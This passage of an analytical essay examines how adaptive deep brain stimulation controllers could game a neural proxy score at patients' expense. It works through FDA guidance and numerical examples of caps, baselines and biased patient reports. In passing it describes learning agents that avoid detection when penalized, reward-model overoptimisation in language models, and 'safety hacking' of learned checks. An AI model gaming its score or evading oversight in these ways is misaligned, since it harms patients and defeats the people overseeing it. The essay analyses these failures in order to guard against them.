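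Some events, such as a serious fall or several nights without sleep, should trigger a return to the baseline without a statistical test. The clinic can accept false alarms from these triggers if the return is safe and quick.

Repeated testing also weakens the held-out measure when the team retrains after each failure. Suppose training produces five policies that all game the score. If the team keeps a policy after an inconclusive result, each policy has a 20% chance of passing its test, and the chance that at least one of the five would pass is 67%. If the team returns to the baseline after an inconclusive result, the chance that at least one would pass is 12%. In both cases, a policy that passes may have done so by exploiting an error in the outcome measure, so the team should confirm the result with a different measure.

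The controller should not receive the test result as a penalty, because it could learn to avoid detection, as the penalized agent did in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues. The switch back to the baseline should also run on separate software that the controller cannot change.

### What the FDA asks for

Two sets of FDA recommendations apply to parts of this problem. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (final version, September 2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically using a sensor on or in the patient. The FDA notes that parts of this guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but that long-term use may raise issues the guidance does not cover.

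The FDA asks manufacturers to measure how well the sensed variable represents the one they want to control, and where that relationship stops holding. Its example is a device that gives oxygen to newborns. The device aims to control oxygen in the arteries but relies on an estimate from a skin sensor, so the manufacturer has to show how accurate that estimate is across the intended patients. The manufacturer of a neural controller could likewise show how closely beta power follows the patient's movement. But if the manufacturer named beta power itself as the variable to control, it might need to show only that the implant measures beta power accurately.

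Manufacturers should also identify where doctors normally assess the whole patient but the device relies on a single measurement. This would draw attention to symptoms that beta power misses, but it would not test whether those symptoms improve.

The FDA comes closest to describing gaming when it warns that a device can hold a variable steady while the patient gets worse. Staff may not notice the decline because the variable stays too steady to set off the usual alarm. The agency recommends displaying how much treatment the device has delivered and alerting the user when the device stays at maximum output for longer than expected without reaching its target. That alert would miss a controller that games its signal, because such a controller reaches its target easily.

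Other FDA recommendations would help a clinic run the test described here: limits on output and on how fast it can change, a log of every mode change, and a fallback mode for when the device detects a fault. In one of the FDA's examples, a device that loses its sensor continues treatment at a fixed level, much as a neural controller could return to the clinician's setting. Gaming alone would not trigger this fallback, since all the controller's parts would be working.

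The 2023 document does not give specific advice on clinical studies or on the machine-learning aspects of a controller's design. For a device that changes after approval, the FDA's recommendations on predetermined change control plans are more relevant. These plans let a manufacturer get specified software changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the recommendations also cover labelling and the changes that still need a new application. Under the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their impact. The plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*.

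The December 2024 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* covers updates that software makes automatically, including updates that differ between patients, and suggests setting boundaries on them. Manufacturers should decide the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change doesn't meet the criteria and they can't resolve the failure, they should record the failure and not make the change.

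The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. This would help detect gaming that begins after a real improvement. If a first update added an hour of good time a day and a second removed 0.4 hours while beta power kept falling, the patient would still be 0.6 hours better off than on the original device. Only a comparison with the previous version would show that the second update did harm.

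These plans suit occasional updates better than a controller that changes its own rule every day. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said, apparently in November 2024, that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI-enabled device. "Adaptive" here presumably means that the software keeps learning during use, unlike an adaptive stimulator with a fixed rule.

The FDA's 2023 advice on design and testing and its December 2024 advice on data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates do not recommend measuring an outcome independent of the sensed signal. They do not require one either, because neither is legally binding. FDA reviewers can still ask for clinical outcomes when they assess a particular device, and a manufacturer can include them in its acceptance criteria.

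The December 2024 edition calls for independent test data, which the manufacturer did not use for training and which generally come from different clinics. This guards against a policy that works only on the patients it learned from. But if the new data contain only beta power, a policy that lowers beta power without helping patients could pass at every clinic.

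## One example controller under each safeguard

Suppose a controller can adjust only one setting, the amplitude *a*, from 0 to 5 mA. This is an invented example, so the patient's true benefit *V* has an exact value at every amplitude, which no clinic could ever know. The controller's score is a neural measure that improves steadily with current:

*S* = *a*

True benefit rises with the score at first and then falls, as side effects such as slurred speech outweigh any further relief:

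*V* = *a* up to 3 mA

*V* = 6 − *a* above 3 mA

Amplitudes above 4.5 mA cause discomfort. The clinician's baseline is 2.5 mA, which gives a benefit of 2.5. Measurements have no noise.

Up to 3 mA, the score equals the benefit, so a clinic that recorded both only in that range would find a perfect correlation. If the clinic tested the whole range evenly, the correlation would be 0.53, which is still clearly positive even though the amplitude with the highest score has a benefit of only 1.

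### How closely real patients follow these curves

In *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology*, Feldmann, Lofredi and colleagues (2022) raised the current in steps of 0.5 mA and measured resting beta activity and finger-tapping speed. The table gives their averages for patients with slowed movement.

| Amplitude (mA) | Beta activity (% of total power) | Tapping speed (no stimulation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
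| 0 | 4.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.09 | 1.24 |
| 1.0 | 2.27 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| 2.0 | 1.17 | 2.15 |
| 2.5 | 1.12 | 2.10 |

The last step lowered beta activity slightly further but did not make tapping any faster. However, the team stopped at each patient's side-effect threshold, so fewer patients contributed to the last row, and the data can't show whether movement would have slowed at higher currents.

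In *Suppression and Rebound of Pallidal Beta Power*, Cagle, Wong and colleagues (2021) raised the current through a man's pallidal lead from 0 to 5 mA, and his movement became slower above 4 mA. His beta power also rose again, so a controller that minimized beta power would have had a signal to lower the current, which the invented score does not provide.

That warning may not be reliable. When the team stimulated through a neighbouring contact and sensed through a different pair, beta power did not track his symptoms or show the rebound. The evidence is also weak because his slowness changed by only one point on the clinical scale. The team always tested the amplitudes in rising order, so the effects of earlier steps could also have built up.

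Speech problems are another reason to expect benefit to fall before discomfort begins. The review *Speech and Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease, Essential Tremor, and Dystonia* reports that these problems often appear at lower amplitudes than patients need for the best control of movement.

### Results with an accurate measure of benefit

The table shows where the controller ends up under each safeguard. Every row after the second includes the discomfort limit.

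| Method | Amplitude (mA) | Score | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's baseline | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximize the score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximize the score below the discomfort limit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximize the score within 0.5 mA of a fixed baseline | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The same, moving the baseline after each of four updates | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximize the score while benefit is at least 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
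| Maximize the benefit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

**The discomfort limit.** A safe-set rule constrained only by discomfort could correctly certify 4.5 mA as safe, even though the patient would be worse off than on the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. A wider definition of harm would help here. *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation* describes the upper limit as the amplitude above which overstimulation may cause side effects, including impaired speech. If this patient's speech began to suffer at 3 mA, a limit that included speech would stop the controller at the best amplitude.

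**The fixed cap.** The controller goes as far as the cap allows, so the clinician's choice of cap determines the result. A cap of 1 mA would lead to 3.5 mA, where the patient is no better off than at baseline, and a cap of 1.5 mA would lead to 4.0 mA, where the patient is worse off.

Adaptive devices already use limits of this kind. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, the upper limit averaged 0.23 mA above the earlier constant amplitude and the lower limit 0.33 mA below it, among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation and kept the same electrode contact. At the first follow-up visit for adjustments, stimulation had been stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 hemispheres, so the neural signal had made little difference to the dose in those hemispheres.

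The trial in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* was stricter, keeping the amplitude between 50% and 100% of each patient's clinically optimized value. In the example, that range would be 1.25 to 2.5 mA, and the controller would stay at 2.5 mA. It could not overshoot, but it would miss the extra benefit at 3.0 mA.

**The moving baseline.** The four updates set the controller's current to 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 mA, giving benefits of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 respectively. The first update helps the patient, but the second cancels that gain. Comparing each version with the previous one, as the FDA recommends, would reveal the loss at the second update.

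Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a similar choice in a language model over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preferences, retrained the reward model and then trained the language model on it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Returning to the original model before every round was the most robust. When each round started from the latest model, the distance accumulated, and a model that had exploited the reward in an early round was hard to recover. The average true reward then stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

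That experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, and its language model was small. Recovery should also be easier for a stimulator, because the clinic can save the original settings and restore them. But the experiment shows that fresh feedback in every round does not necessarily undo the effect of a moving baseline.

**A minimum benefit.** Requiring a benefit of at least 2.5 allows amplitudes from 2.5 to 3.5 mA, and the controller chooses 3.5 mA because it scores highest. The score rises by 1 but the patient gains nothing, which is gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking, because they reserve that term for policies that do worse than the baseline. Their definition helps detect harm, but a clinic using it would miss a controller that delivers 40% more current for no extra benefit.

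*Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* describes a similar rule. The team tested each participant's gait at several amplitudes in random order. They set the upper limit above the usual clinical amplitude only if the higher setting did not worsen gait. Otherwise, they kept the limit at the clinical amplitude. This rule protects gait, but it would still allow an increase in amplitude that impaired speech and left gait unchanged.

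### When the patient's report is biased

A clinic has no direct access to *V*, so suppose it relies on the patient's report, and stimulation inflates that report by *b* points per milliamp:

*R* = *V* + *ba*

Stimulation can affect how patients judge their condition, but nobody has measured *b* for an actual rating, so the values here are illustrative. In the table, the controller either maximizes the report, or maximizes the score while keeping the report at least as good as on the baseline. The discomfort limit applies throughout. True benefit is in brackets.

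| Bias *b* | Maximize the report | Maximize the score, report no worse than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 mA (3.0) | 3.5 mA (2.5) |
| 0.25 | 3.0 mA (3.0) | 3.83 mA (2.17) |
| 0.5 | 3.0 mA (3.0) | 4.5 mA (1.5) |
| 0.9 | 3.0 mA (3.0) | 4.5 mA (1.5) |
| 1.5 | 4.5 mA (1.5) | 4.5 mA (1.5) |

With a bias of 0.5, the patient reports 3.75 at the baseline, of which 2.5 points are benefit and 1.25 are bias. At 4.5 mA the patient also reports 3.75, but 1.5 points are benefit and 2.25 are bias. Because the two reports are equal, 4.5 mA satisfies the constraint even though the patient has lost 1 point of benefit.

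For a bias below 1, the highest amplitude that the constraint accepts is:

3.5 + *b*/(1 − *b*)

The discomfort limit applies instead once this value exceeds 4.5 mA. Under the formula, even a small bias permits some harmful amplitudes, and the permitted range grows faster as bias increases. The first 0.25 of bias adds 0.33 mA to the range, and the next 0.25 adds 0.67 mA.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls this failure safety hacking, defined as selecting an output that passes a learned safety check but violates the true constraint. The paper studies AI systems that use such a check, along with a learned reward, to select among candidate outputs. In the example with a bias of 0.5, the check accepts amplitudes from 2.5 to 4.5 mA, and those above 3.5 mA are false positives. An amplitude picked at random from this range would be harmful half the time,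 but the controller always picks a harmful one because the highest score is at the top of the range.

Maximizing the report is more robust here, because the controller stops raising the current when the report starts to fall. Above 3 mA, each extra milliamp removes 1 point of benefit and adds *b* points of bias, so the report falls as long as *b* is below 1. If *b* is 1, the report is the same at every amplitude from 3 mA upwards. If *b* is above 1, the report keeps rising and the controller raises the current to the discomfort limit.

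A bias below 1 still makes the search harder when ratings are noisy. The reports at 3.0 and 4.5 mA differ by 1.5 points without bias, by 0.75 points with a bias of 0.5, and by 0.15 points with a bias of 0.9. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a test with 80% power needs about 7, 28 and 700 ratings at each amplitude, respectively, to detect these differences.

### How the fixed cap bounds the loss

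The cap doesn't depend on the report, so bias in the report cannot loosen it. With a cap of 0.5 mA around the baseline, the controller can choose only amplitudes from 2.0 to 3.0 mA. For every bias in the table, both methods choose 3.0 mA and the patient gets the full benefit of 3.

The result is worse if stimulation lowers the patient's mood enough to outweigh the benefit. With a bias of −1.5, the patient's report falls whenever the current rises, so without the cap, a controller that maximizes the report would turn stimulation off and the benefit would drop to 0. With the cap, the controller stops at 2.0 mA, where the benefit is 2.

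That is the lowest benefit anywhere in the permitted range. If benefit changes by at most *m* per milliamp and the cap is *d* milliamps, then:

benefit ≥ baseline benefit − *md*

Here *m* is 1 and *d* is 0.5, so the patient can't lose more than 0.5 points, whatever the score or the report. The 2*Me* bound gives no useful limit here, because two fixed amplitudes have no situations in common. A clinic that would accept a loss of at most 0.3 points could use the formula to set the cap at 0.3 mA.

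The patient can lose the full 0.5 points even when the report is accurate. If the clinician had already found the best amplitude, 3.0 mA, a controller that maximized the score would move to 3.5 mA, and the benefit would fall from 3.0 to 2.5. The cap helped in the earlier table only because the baseline was below the peak.

With a moving baseline, the maximum possible loss grows by *md* at every update, reaching 2 points after four updates. The actual loss is 1 point because the first update was an improvement.

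The guarantee has three other limitations. It covers only the settings that the cap restricts, so a controller that can also change the frequency or contact needs limits on those too. Someone has to estimate *m*, as with SafeOpt's maximum slope. The guarantee is relative to the baseline's current benefit, which can fall. If the best amplitude dropped to 2 mA and benefit fell by 1 point per milliamp above it, the baseline would provide only 1.5 points, and a capped controller at 3.0 mA would provide 1 point.

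### Which results depend on the chosen curves

A different benefit curve can change the ranking of the methods. If benefit kept rising up to the discomfort limit, maximizing the score below that limit would be the best method, with a benefit of 4.5, and the fixed cap would give the patient 1.5 points less. In simulations built to look for a benefit that rises and then falls, Karwowski and colleagues found the pattern in only about a fifth of their runs.

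The sharp peak at 3 mA is what makes the reported optimum immune to a bias below 1. Most real responses are probably more rounded. Take this curve, which also peaks at 3 mA:

*V* = 3 − (*a* − 3)²/2

The report is now highest at 3 + *b* milliamps, so any bias moves the controller away from the best amplitude. A bias of 0.5 moves it to 3.5 mA, but the patient loses only 0.125 points because the curve is nearly flat near its peak. With the same bias, the constraint based on the report again accepts amplitudes up to 4.5 mA.

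Accurate, noise-free measurements also favour the methods that use outcomes. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found that standard optimizers often fail when effects are small, so maximizing the benefit might not find 3.0 mA if the measurements were noisy.

Other results hold for any curve. If the measurement is accurate and the search is complete, no method can do better than maximizing the true benefit over the same range. A minimum on the true benefit keeps the patient's benefit at or above that level, but a minimum on discomfort or on a biased report does not. The fixed cap limits the loss to *md* without any measurement of the patient, provided *m* is the fastest rate at which the benefit can change within the cap.
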